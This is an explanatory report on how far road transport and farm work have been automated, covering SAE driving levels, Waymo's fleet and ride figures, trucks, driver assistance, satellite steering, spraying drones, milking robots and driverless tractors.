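# Automation of road transport and food production: how far and how fast it went, and what it shows about delegating critical infrastructure

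## What is being handed over, and why do roads and food count as critical infrastructure?

Automating road transport and food production means gradually handing over driving, field work, animal care and food distribution from people to machines. On the road, this ranges from cars that steer and brake while a driver watches to robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver inside. On farms, it includes tractors that steer by satellite, field machines that work with nobody in the cab, and robots that milk cows without a person present. In warehouses between the farm and the shop, machines sort, store and carry food. Farmers have used some of this equipment for decades, but robotaxis began carrying the public only in the past ten years.

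Governments class transport and food as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Their automation is therefore an early record of what happens when a society hands part of an essential service to machines.

### Why transport and food are on the list

In 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure as physical and virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would badly weaken national security, the economy, or public health or safety. That definition remains law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. A 1998 presidential directive had used a narrower definition, covering systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government".

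The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, sorts it into 16 sectors. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists Transportation Systems and Food and Agriculture alongside energy, water, dams and nuclear reactors. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council through which officials and companies had discussed threats in confidence. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports that a new system called ANCHOR-CI replaces it. Although the council was gone, food and agriculture was still one of the 16 sectors in November 2026, when the federal auditor GAO published *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026).

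Both sectors are very large. CISA's *Transportation Systems Sector* lists more than 4 million miles of roadway and 600,000 bridges in the road part of the transport sector, along with trucks, school buses, driver licensing and traffic management. CISA's *Food and Agriculture Sector* puts the number of farms at about 1.9 million and also counts more than 700,000 restaurants and upwards of 220,000 registered plants that make, process or store food. Farming, food and related industries account for 5.6% of US economic output and 10.4% of employment, and almost all of the food sector is privately owned. The food sector depends on the transport sector to move products and livestock, so a serious failure on the roads would soon disrupt the food supply.

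Hardly any single farm or truck would meet the 2001 test, but a country cannot do without their combined output. Carleton University's *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* makes this argument for Canada, where farmers are private operators but "collectively they perform a critical-infrastructure function". American policy has moved partway towards the same view. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from guarding a list of vital assets towards keeping functions going, so that any one component matters less. This involves studying how systems depend on one another, agreeing industry standards, planning and training for failures, and building in redundancy. A food supply spread over 1.9 million separately run farms already has some redundancy. Automation could reduce it if many of those farms came to depend on the same software or satellite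 signal, which is one reason to care about machines that seem trivial individually.

### Who has to act when the system fails

The car industry grades driving automation on a six-level scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering society SAE International. The level is most useful for telling who has to act when the system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions its makers designed it for. People often read it instead as a score of how capable a car is.

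| Level | SAE's name | What the system does while engaged | Who acts when it cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most, warnings or a moment of emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
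| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All of the driving, within set limits | A person on standby, usually after an alert |
| 4 | High driving automation | All of the driving, within set limits | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | All of the driving, wherever a person could drive | The system |

Most people now use "driver assistance" to mean Level 2, although SAE gives that name to Level 1. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and remains the driver. The software may misread a lane marking without warning the driver, who has to notice the error and correct it.

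At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must stay able to respond. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which someone can hear and react to without having monitored it. If a Level 3 system driving through a freeway traffic jam meets a crash scene it cannot handle, it alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage. Some failures, such as a burst tire, come without an alert, and SAE expects the person to feel the car pull to one side and take over.

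A driverless vehicle here means a Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself within set limits. At Level 4 and above, nobody inside is responsible for taking over. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language version of the scale, separates trips on which you must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which you must do so only "in order to reach your destination". A person who sleeps through the prompt is in danger on the first kind of trip, but on the second kind the worst likely result is waking up in a parked car.

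Three further terms fill out the scale.

*Operating limits*, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the places, roads, speeds, hours and weather a system is designed for. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that collects parts from a seaport and delivers them to a warehouse 30 miles away, only in daylight and on one prescribed route. That truck would be Level 4, the same level as a robotaxi that covers a whole city at night in the rain. The level therefore doesn't indicate how broad a system's operating limits are.

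*Fallback* is what the machine or a person does when the machine cannot go on. For a Level 4 vehicle, it ends in a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. In SAE's example, a vehicle in a city center suffers a fault, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. A vehicle that halts in its own lane can also meet the definition. Stopping lowers that vehicle's risk of a crash, but the definition does not cover the effect on traffic behind it.

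*Remote assistance* is help that a driverless vehicle gets from staff elsewhere. For example, a vehicle may stop at unannounced roadworks and signal that it cannot proceed. An employee looks through its cameras and sends a new path, which the vehicle then drives by itself. In another SAE example, the employee recognizes an obstacle as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to drive over it. If the employee steered or braked in real time, SAE would call it remote driving and would not count it as automation. Companies differ in how much evidence they publish on how often staff step in.

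The scale has weaknesses that affect nearly every statistic based on it. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the freeway and Level 0 in town. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intended the driver and the car to divide the work, so an observer cannot determine it by watching the car. A car that made no mistakes for a year would still be at Level 2 if its maker had designed it to need a watchful driver. The definitions may also change, since the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists its equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, as due for revision.

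### The farm counterpart

Farm machines fall into three broad arrangements, and the same question about failure helps to sort them.

Automatic steering in farm machinery is similar to driver assistance on the road. A satellite receiver guides a tractor or harvester along a line while an operator sits in the cab. A correction signal from a ground station or another satellite improves the accuracy of the position from metres to centimetres. The operator watches for obstacles, monitors the plough or seeder behind, and takes over steering if the signal is lost.

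A driverless tractor does field work with nobody in the cab, usually while someone supervises it from a phone or tablet. When it detects something it cannot classify, it stops and the supervisor decides what it should do next. This is similar to a robotaxi with remote assistance, except that a tractor stopped in a field doesn't block anyone.

Milking robots are the least like road vehicles. A cow walks into the stall when she chooses, and the machine identifies her, cleans the udder, attaches the cups and lets her out. No one needs to be present. If the robot breaks down, it can alert the farmer, but stopping is a poor fallback because the herd still needs milking within hours.

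Farm machines have no automation scale as settled as SAE's. *Towards a Standard Taxonomy for Levels of Automation in Heavy-Duty Mobile Machinery* (2021) reported that makers of heavy working machines had no commonly accepted scale and each adapted SAE's in their own way. One reason it gave for the poor fit is that SAE's levels cover only driving, while these machines also handle material. Standards have improved a little since then. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) covers the safe design of "partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous" farm machines. *How Industry Standards Are Shaping the Future of Autonomous Equipment*, an overview from the equipment makers' association AEM, also lists farm standards for automatic guidance and robotic feeding, but these too are safety standards, and the taxonomy it lists is for earth-moving machines.

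Companies and the trade press fill the gap with their own scales. Trimble, which sells guidance equipment, prefers a series of stages that starts with a light bar showing the driver where to steer. Power & Motion's *The 5 Levels of Autonomy in Off-Highway Equipment* calls its Level 4 "supervised automation" and acknowledges that this differs from SAE's meaning. "Level 4" in a tractor brochure may therefore not mean the same thing as it does on a robotaxi. The *GRDC USQ Autonomy Technical Review*, an Australian study of farm machinery, says that the lack of an agreed definition of operating limits slows development, and that tight limits helped get driverless cars onto the road.

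### The task, the decisions and the responsibility

"Handed over" can mean that a machine does the physical work, that it makes the decisions, or that the person is no longer responsible for the result, and one of these often happens without the others.

The robotaxi stuck at roadworks does all the steering and braking, even while it is receiving help. It also makes most of the moment-to-moment decisions, such as when to change lanes or how long to wait for a pedestrian. But an employee chose the path around the roadworks, the passenger chose the destination, and the company decided which streets and hours to serve. SAE International leaves the choice of where and when to travel out of its definition of driving, so even Level 5 does not include it. SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", and a level does not settle who pays after a crash. The passenger has no part in the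 driving, and somebody at the company has to deal with the police and emergency services, a job that SAE counts as part of running a fleet.

On a tractor with automatic steering, by contrast, the operator marks a line across the field, and the software works out parallel passes and keeps the tractor on them more steadily than most people could. The machine may steer for hours, but the operator chose the line, judged that the soil was dry enough, and set the speed and depth. The operator also stays in the cab and is responsible for any damage, such as a broken fence, so little besides steering has been handed over. A milking robot takes over more, even though it never leaves the barn, because its software also decides whether a cow is due for milking or should be sent away. The farmer is still responsible for the animal.

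Delegation is awkward when a machine takes over a task but a person remains responsible for it. SAE states explicitly that a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The machine is then steering, nobody is making the decisions that the design leaves to the driver, and the driver may still have to answer for the outcome.

### Counting what has moved

Figures for the extent of automation are easy to find but easy to misread, because many are counts given without a total for comparison. A million driverless miles, for example, may be few compared with the miles people drove in the same city over the same period.

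The choice of what to count as one asset matters as much. The Congressional Research Service recounts that when the Department of Homeland Security began to list the country's critical assets, San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one item, while New York entered its subway stations separately. Because the cities counted differently, their totals could not be used to compare their rail systems.

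Automation figures have the same problem. The number of cars sold with driver assistance overstates its use, since owners may rarely switch it on. Miles driven with the system engaged would be a better measure. Counting vehicles understates robotaxis' share of miles driven, because a taxi works for much of the day while a private car mostly sits parked. The share also depends on whether the comparison is with all driving or only with driving inside the vehicles' operating limits.

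Because farms vary in size, the share of farms that use a technology can differ widely from the share of land it covers. If ten farms have 1,000 acres each, ninety have 50, and only the ten large ones buy automatic steering, then 10% of farms have it, but so does 69% of the land. Acres are therefore a better measure than farms for field work, and cows are a better measure than dairy farms for milking. In warehouses the natural unit is the order, but an order handled by a robot may be only partly automated, because the robot may carry the shelf to a worker who still picks out the items by hand.

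## How much driving do machines do today?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. Its cars drive about one in every 16,500 miles driven on American roads, or 0.006%. Its share is much larger in the few cities where most of its cars operate. Cars with driver assistance cover many more miles, but the person in the driver's seat remains responsible for the driving.

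### Waymo's fleet

Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but Bloomberg pieced together a count by city that gives at least 3,800 vehicles at the start of September 2026. The blogger Herger (2026) reproduces the count in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*.

| Metropolitan area | Vehicles | Operating area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
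| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | More than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 60 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | Dozens each | Roughly 50 to 60 each |

Waymo offered robotaxi service in 14 cities after the September launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger counts 15 by listing San José separately from San Francisco. By mid-October the fleet had about 4,000 vehicles, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. A later post by Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), gives a figure of up to 4,500.

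The operating areas in the table add up to nearly 1,600 square miles. In late October Waymo announced almost 250 more in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But area is a poor guide to the amount of driving, because Phoenix has a slightly larger operating area than San Francisco and fewer than half as many cars.

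Regulatory filings can mislead in the same way. Waymo's latest report to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state, lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. Hubbard (2026) points out in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that this matches the territory the commission approved in August. The public version blacks out the number of trips in each tract, so readers cannot tell from it where people are riding.

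### Rides, and the target of a million a week

California has the most reliable numbers because companies must report their trips to the commission. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month in the state so far. That is about 51,000 a day, or 357,000 a week.

National figures are less precise and come out irregularly. In Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive discussed a new Waymo vehicle, the Ojai, but gave no count of rides or cars. In October, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* put the average at more than 500,000 paid rides a week. The investment research firm Sacra also gives a figure of more than 500,000 trips a week, for November 4.

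Herger's estimate is much higher, at about 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week. It starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and scales that up by fleet size. But the state data imply an average of 1.4 million rides a month for all of California in the second quarter. Herger seems to have mistaken the statewide figure for a regional one, which would make the national estimate nearly double what it should be.

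If the half-million figure is about right, California accounts for about 70% of Waymo's rides with a little over half of its cars. A car in California would then complete about 24 rides a day, and a car elsewhere about half as many. Several of the services elsewhere are only months old, which may explain part of the gap. The gap may also be smaller than this, because "more than 500,000" is a minimum.

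Waymo aimed to provide more than one million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to the market-news item *Waymo Quadruples Weekly Rides to 400,000 and Targets One Million in 2026*. In early November, with eight weeks left, it was providing about half that number. Stumpf, citing Semafor's reporting, says that Waymo wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of the year, which would be enough for a million rides a week at the current national rate per vehicle. Sacra put the fleet at about 4,000 on November 4, so both weekly rides and the fleet would have to double in two months.

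More cars would not necessarily bring more passengers, either. California's record September was only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April, although the fleet had kept growing.

### Miles with nobody aboard

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. They carried no rider for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. On some of these empty miles, the car is driving to its next passenger. On the rest, Waymo has not yet assigned the car a ride, and those miles grew by half in three months.

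According to the commission's figures, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the quarter, averaging 4.25 miles each. That makes about 17.3 million miles with a passenger, or 52% of the total.

Hubbard suggests several causes that the data cannot separate. The fleet grew during a slow July and August. Waymo may have sent cars into new territory before opening it to riders. It had also stopped using freeways for more than two months and gradually returned to them from the end of July, which may have left cars in the wrong places.

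Robotaxis, like human taxi drivers, cover some miles without a passenger. These empty miles add to traffic but don't replace trips that passengers would otherwise have driven, so counting them overstates how much driving people have handed over. Total miles driven is the right measure of a machine's exposure to crashes and breakdowns, while passenger miles are a better measure of how much people rely on it. In California, passenger miles are about half of total miles.

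### The share of all driving

Waymo's safety page counts 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle, from the start of the service to June 2026. The company was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), which comes to about 200 million a year. Vehicles of all kinds travel roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year on US roads:

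200 million ÷ 3.3 trillion ≈ 0.00006, or 0.006%

The ride counts give almost the same total. Half a million rides a week is 26 million a year. At California's average of 4.25 miles per ride, that is about 110 million passenger miles. Adding empty driving in the same proportion as in California brings the total to about 212 million miles.

Both estimates could be somewhat low. Waymo's safety page covers only Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, which together had about four fifths of the fleet in September. If cars in the remaining cities drove as much as the others, the annual total would be nearer 250 million miles, or just under 0.008% of the national figure. California's mileage also rose by 18% between the second and third quarters. Neither correction raises the share to 0.01%.

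Other denominators give quite different impressions:

- **Vehicles.** The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so 4,000 robotaxis are about 0.0014% of them. The share of miles is some four times larger because each robotaxi covers around 50,000 miles a year, against 11,000 or 12,000 for an average vehicle.
- **Passenger miles.** If the rest of the country resembles California, leaving out empty miles cuts Waymo's share to about 0.003%.
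- **California only.** At its third-quarter pace, Waymo drives about 133 million miles a year in the state. Vehicles there travel somewhat over 300 billion, which puts Waymo's share at about 0.04%, or one mile in 2,500.

The share must be higher still within Waymo's own operating limits. Nearly a third of the national fleet works in and around San Francisco, and a resident there could reasonably think driverless cars had already arrived.

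Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, paid for partly with the $5 billion it borrowed in October. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, together they would drive a billion miles a year, or 0.03% of the current national total. To reach 1%, the company would need about 660,000 vehicles.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's robotaxis are best counted in two groups, because some carry an employee and some do not. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began running some cars there with no employee on board. Its ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area started in 2025 with a driver behind the wheel. That is driver assistance under the SAE definitions, even though passengers book through a robotaxi app.

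By late October 2026 Tesla's robotaxi area in Houston was about 250 square miles, according to Lambert, or five times the area Bloomberg listed for Waymo there in September. The comparison with Phoenix and San Francisco is a reason for caution, because a company can enlarge its service area much faster than it can put driverless cars on the road. Stumpf judges that Tesla "isn't close to matching Waymo's current scale".

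Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. It opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began taking riders in San Francisco two months later. The early rides were free because Zoox still lacked the federal exemption it needed to charge for trips in a vehicle without standard controls. Zoox had only a few dozen vehicles then, so including them would hardly have changed the national figure for driving done by machines.

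### China, the Gulf and Europe

China is the only other country with robotaxi services on a similar scale. The search company Baidu reported that its service, Apollo Go, gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and passed 250,000 a week that October. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide had close to 750 at about the same time, in a fleet of some 1,600 automated vehicles that also included buses, vans and street sweepers.

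These figures are a year older than Waymo's and come from the companies themselves, so they show little more than the order of magnitude. They also count different things: Baidu's figure covers rides with nobody at the wheel, while a fleet total can include cars that still carry a safety driver or are waiting for a permit.

WeRide and the ride-hailing company Uber began commercial rides without a safety driver in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, starting on Yas Island, a leisure district. Chinese companies supply much of the self-driving technology in the Gulf, and Baidu and Pony.ai have both worked towards services in Dubai.

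Europe is further behind. Waymo plans to start in Germany by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo was also testing in London and Tokyo in October 2026, and Herger lists France, Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands among the planned countries. Test miles driven with a person ready to take over do not count as rider-only miles.

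### Trucks

Driverless trucks on public highways cover far fewer miles than robotaxis. Aurora, an American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, the trucks' manufacturer, asked it to. Aurora said the observer would not drive and that the software remained responsible for stopping safely. By that description the trucks still operated at Level 4, so a truck called driverless may have someone in the driver's seat.

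Aurora's trucks had covered 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025, about what one long-haul trucker drives in a year. By then the company had added a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, and hoped to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026.

Kodiak, another American developer, started on private roads in the Permian Basin of West Texas, where its trucks carry sand for oil and gas drilling with no one on board. Its customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, had about ten of these trucks in late 2025. In China, Pony.ai has tested convoys in which a person drives the first truck and automated trucks follow it.

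Automation is much further along in mines and ports than on public roads. At the Yimin open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia, the operator began using 100 driverless electric trucks in May 2025, and large iron ore mines in Australia have run driverless haul trucks for years. A container terminal in Rotterdam has used driverless carriers since 1993. The owner of such a site can keep pedestrians out, fix the routes and set the speed limit, which removes most of what makes driving on a city street difficult. These machines do a great deal of heavy transport, but almost none of it appears in road mileage statistics.

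### Driver assistance and Level 3

A person supervises most of the driving that machines do on public roads. In China, 63% of new passenger cars sold in the first seven months of 2025 could steer and control their speed at the same time, according to its industry ministry. The share among all cars on the road is lower because most are older.

Carmakers rarely publish the share of miles their customers drive with these systems switched on. Tesla comes closest, with figures for its more advanced package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla reported about 1.1 million active customers for it at the end of 2025, roughly one for every eight cars it had ever delivered. By then, those customers had driven about 7 billion miles with the system engaged since its first release, some 25 times Waymo's rider-only total as of June 2026. General Motors reported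 700 million miles by October 2025 for Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road.

Both totals are larger than Waymo's, but they include miles driven with a person at the wheel supervising the system. A driver who corrects the system twice on a 20-mile trip still adds nearly 20 miles to the company's count, and we can't tell from the count what would have happened without the corrections. A rider-only mile is one the vehicle completed with nobody inside to correct it, although staff may have helped remotely.

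Level 3, which lets the driver stop watching the road, has spread very little. Mercedes-Benz has sold a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany since 2022 and later in California and Nevada. It works only on certain highways, at up to 95 km/h in Germany and 40 mph in the two states, so an owner who doesn't regularly commute by motorway would seldom be able to use it. Mercedes left it out of its updated flagship, the S-Class, in January 2026. China's industry ministry, by contrast, approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on designated roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

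## How much farm work do machines do today?

Automatic steering guides machinery over about three quarters of the land planted with field crops in the main American grain regions, nearly always with an operator in the cab. Field work with nobody in the cab is still very rare, and fewer than 50 American farms planted crops that way in spring 2026. Milking is more automated than field work, and on some dairy farms robots do all of it, day and night.

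The most regular figures come from dealers who sell seed, fertilizer and pesticides to farmers. The *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) asked 93 dealers what share of the acres in their area each technology covered.

| Task | Share of acres, 2025 | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic steering | 74% | Sits in the cab, sets the line, watches the implement |
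| Shutting off sprayer sections to avoid overlap | 60% | Drives the sprayer |
| Shutting off planter rows to avoid overlap | 52% | Drives the tractor, refills the seed |
| Varying fertilizer rates from a map | 43% | Approves the map, drives |
| Spraying or spreading by drone | 8% | Loads, launches and watches the drone |
| Detecting weeds by camera on a sprayer | 5% | Drives the sprayer |
| Hauling grain in a driverless cart | 5% | Drives the combine and directs the cart |
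| Weeding by robot | 2% | Sets up and supervises the robot |

These are dealers' estimates, mostly from the Midwest, and different dealers answer each year. The small percentages are not very reliable. For example, dealers put driverless grain carts at 5% of acres in 2022, when few such carts had gone on sale. But the results clearly show that automatic steering is much more common than technology that replaces the operator. Robotics has "not yet materialized to any extent" on American row-crop farms, according to the survey. CropLife's *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026) summarizes the 2026 edition, which found that drone spraying was rising quickly, while camera weed detection and driverless grain carts were still mostly in single digits.

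### Steering by satellite

A satellite receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so tiny errors in the satellites' clocks or a slight delay in the atmosphere shift the result by metres. A position that is off by metres is accurate enough for finding a field but not for planting straight rows.

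A correction signal removes most of the error. It comes from a base station at a precisely surveyed point. If satellite positioning puts the station 1.4 metres too far east, it will put a tractor a few kilometres away too far east by almost the same amount, because both receive signals from the same satellites through the same air. The station broadcasts its measurements by radio or over the phone network, and the tractor's receiver subtracts the shared error. The most accurate method, real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), also compares the radio waves themselves, which are about 19 centimetres long. Measuring a fraction of one wave reduces the error to a centimetre or two.

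The steering computer then compares the tractor's position and heading with the planned line and turns the wheels to close the gap. It also corrects for slopes, where the tractor's tilt puts the roof antenna downhill of the wheels. The savings come from reducing overlap between passes. An operator who overlaps each pass of a 40-foot planter by one foot plants 2.5% of the field twice.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has measured the use of these systems for each crop, but the series in its *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era* stops in 2019. The table combines data from USDA's *Most row crop acreage is now managed using auto-steer and guidance systems* and *Largest farms most likely to adopt precision agriculture guidance systems*. The second source sorts the growers of each crop into five equal groups by farm size.

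| Crop and last survey year | Share of acres | Largest fifth of farms | Smallest fifth of farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 2016 | 58.4% | 73% | 10% |
| Winter wheat, 2017 | 55.9% | 82% | 7% |
| Soybeans, 2018 | 54.5% | 68% | 11% |
| Cotton, 2019 | 64.5% | 67% | 50% |

Sorghum was even higher, at 72.9% of acres in 2019. Cotton was unusual because even among the smallest growers, half had guidance.

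USDA's *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (2024) reports the share of farms, rather than acres, using automatic steering. In 2023, 9% of small crop farms, 52% of midsize ones and 70% of large ones used it. Midsize and large family farms make up only 10% of American farms but harvest 67% of the cropland, so automatic steering can cover most of the land even though most farmers don't own it.

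Other surveys give very different percentages, depending on which farmers they cover. Purdue University (2026) found that nearly 80% of farms in a Kansas sample used automated guidance by 2022. In a May 2026 survey of 217 American and Canadian farmers by the machinery maker CNH, the figure was 89%, according to Farmers Hotline's *CNH Report Finds Precision Tech Gains Ground* (2026), but CNH sells guidance and may have reached customers who already like it. USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) found that only 22% of all farms used any precision technology, from satellite guidance to electronic ear tags. That survey counts any place that sells $1,000 of produce a year as a farm.

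The same survey found 27% in 2023, but farmers probably aren't giving up the equipment. New Jersey's figure fell from 27% to 9% in two years, which is hard to believe for machinery that lasts a decade or more. The dealers' estimate for automatic steering has stayed between 69% and 77% of acres since 2021, so adoption seems to have levelled off at the acres where it is profitable.

Figures from other countries are older or measure something different. Most Australian grain growers already had automatic steering by the early 2010s. The very large soybean farms of central Brazil have the same reasons to buy it as large American farms, while many European farms are too small to recover the cost quickly. China has fitted around two million farm machines with terminals for its BeiDou satellites, but many of these record where a machine has worked and do not steer it.

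Automatic steering does more to ease the operator's work than to replace the operator. Among American farms that use it, 64% told USDA that reducing fatigue was one reason they adopted it, and half cited saving labor time.

### Spraying from the ground and the air

Many sprayers already turn their spray on and off automatically. The software maps the ground the sprayer has covered and shuts off each section of the boom when it passes over ground already sprayed. A variable-rate system also changes the dose from place to place, following a map that the farmer or an adviser made from soil tests or past yields.

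A camera-guided sprayer makes this choice plant by plant. Cameras along the boom photograph the ground ahead, software distinguishes weeds from crop, and the nozzle above each weed opens for a fraction of a second. Simpler versions can only distinguish green from brown, so they work on bare ground before the crop comes up. With either type, a person drives the sprayer, fills the tank, chooses the chemical and decides whether the wind is low enough to spray.

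Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, counted about five million acres treated with its See & Spray system in 2025. The United States plants roughly 300 million acres of field crops, so even if all the treated acres were in the country, they would make up less than 2% of that area. The dealers' 5% includes other brands and gives more weight to the Midwest, where such machines sell best. Cost seems to be holding the technology back. A third of the dealers who offered camera weed detection in 2026 lost money on it, and half did not know whether they made a profit, according to CropLife (2026).

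Drones have spread faster. A spraying drone flies a planned route a few metres above the crop, holds its height and speed, and returns when its tank or battery runs low. Spraying fungicide on corn made up about two thirds of the drone work that American dealers reported in 2024. By the time fungal disease appears, the corn is often taller than a person, and a ground sprayer would have to drive through it.

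Half of American dealers offered drone application in 2026, directly or through a contractor. The flying is automated, but in 2024 the average crew still had about two workers for one or two drones, to mix chemicals, swap batteries and watch the sky. A tractor-drawn sprayer needs one person. By 2026, setting up a drone crew cost around $145,000 and running it cost around $36,000 a month, both more than double the 2024 figures, although few dealers answered those questions.

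China uses far more of these drones than the United States. Its agriculture ministry counted about 250,000 crop-spraying drones in 2024, and contractors fly many of them over rice and wheat for villages whose younger people have left for the cities. Without a drone, a worker there often sprays from a tank carried on their back, so a drone saves more labor than it does in Iowa and keeps the worker out of the spray. Chinese statistics on treated area count a field four times if it is sprayed four times, so they can't be compared with the American shares of acres.

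### Milking

A milking robot handles one cow at a time, around the clock:

1. The cow walks into the stall, usually because it dispenses feed. A reader identifies her by the tag on her collar or ear.
2. The software checks when she was last milked and how much milk to expect. If it is too soon, the gate opens and she leaves without being milked.
3. An arm cleans the teats with brushes or a washing cup and draws off the first milk, which is more likely to carry bacteria.
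4. A laser or 3D camera locates the teats, and the arm attaches four cups, one after another. If the cow shifts, it tries again.
5. Each cup comes off separately when the flow from that teat slows down.
6. Sensors check the milk's color and electrical conductivity, which change when a cow has an infected udder. The machine diverts abnormal milk to a separate container and alerts the farmer.
7. The arm sprays the teats with disinfectant, and the exit gate opens.

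On a farm with milking robots, the farmer still fetches cows that haven't come in, treats the sick ones, replaces worn parts and answers alarms at night. But nobody has to be in the barn to milk at five in the morning and again in the afternoon. Of the American farms with these robots, 77% named saving labor time as a reason for buying them.

In 2023, 19% of large American farms that produced milk used milking robots, according to USDA. This is the latest national figure, and it counts farms, so the share of cows milked by robots could be quite different. The largest dairies are reluctant to use robots partly because they would need so many. If each visit takes seven minutes and each cow comes 2.5 times a day, 60 cows occupy a robot for 17.5 hours. A dairy with 3,000 cows would need about 50 robots, all of which need cleaning and servicing. Many dairies of that size instead use a large rotating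 platform, where a few workers attach the milking cups as the cows ride past.

Milking robots suit family farms with 60 or 120 cows and expensive labor, and farms like this are common in much of northern Europe. In the early 2020s, robots collected more than half of Norway's milk, and about a third of Dutch dairy farms had them.

### How a driverless tractor works

Most driverless tractors are ordinary tractors with a kit added. Sabanto, a company in Iowa, sells its kit for smaller tractors for $70,000. PTx Trimble, a brand of the machinery maker AGCO, sells a kit called OutRun. Deere offers both an upgrade for tractors already in use and new models with the parts built in.

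The farmer first records the field's boundary and marks places where the tractor must slow down or not work, such as a wet hollow or a grass strip. The software covers the rest of the field with parallel passes and plans the turns. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a digital driver that carries out a simple field task from a map with little human input. The kit turns the plan into commands for the tractor's steering and speed and for the implement it pulls.

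The kit also needs to detect obstacles, such as a parked pickup, because the positioning system can't. Sabanto uses video cameras and mounts infrared sensors on the cab and front of the tractor. Deere surrounds the tractor with cameras, and its software sorts what they show into ground the tractor can cross and objects it can't. According to John Deere, when the system detects an obstacle or a mechanical fault, the tractor stops and the farmer gets a phone alert with live video. A false alarm delays work by a few minutes, so it is reasonable to design the system to stop the tractor even when a problem is uncertain.

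Tillage, or loosening the soil before planting, was an obvious place to start automating because the tractor carries no seed that could run out and a poor pass can be repeated. Hauling grain is harder because two machines have to move together. With PTx Trimble's OutRun, the combine's operator calls a driverless tractor and cart alongside. The tractor matches the combine's speed while the combine unloads grain into the cart, then drives to the edge of the field. This lets one person do the field work of two, although somebody still has to move the grain into a truck. Miller (2025) reports that PTx Trimble began with grain carts and added tillage in 2025.

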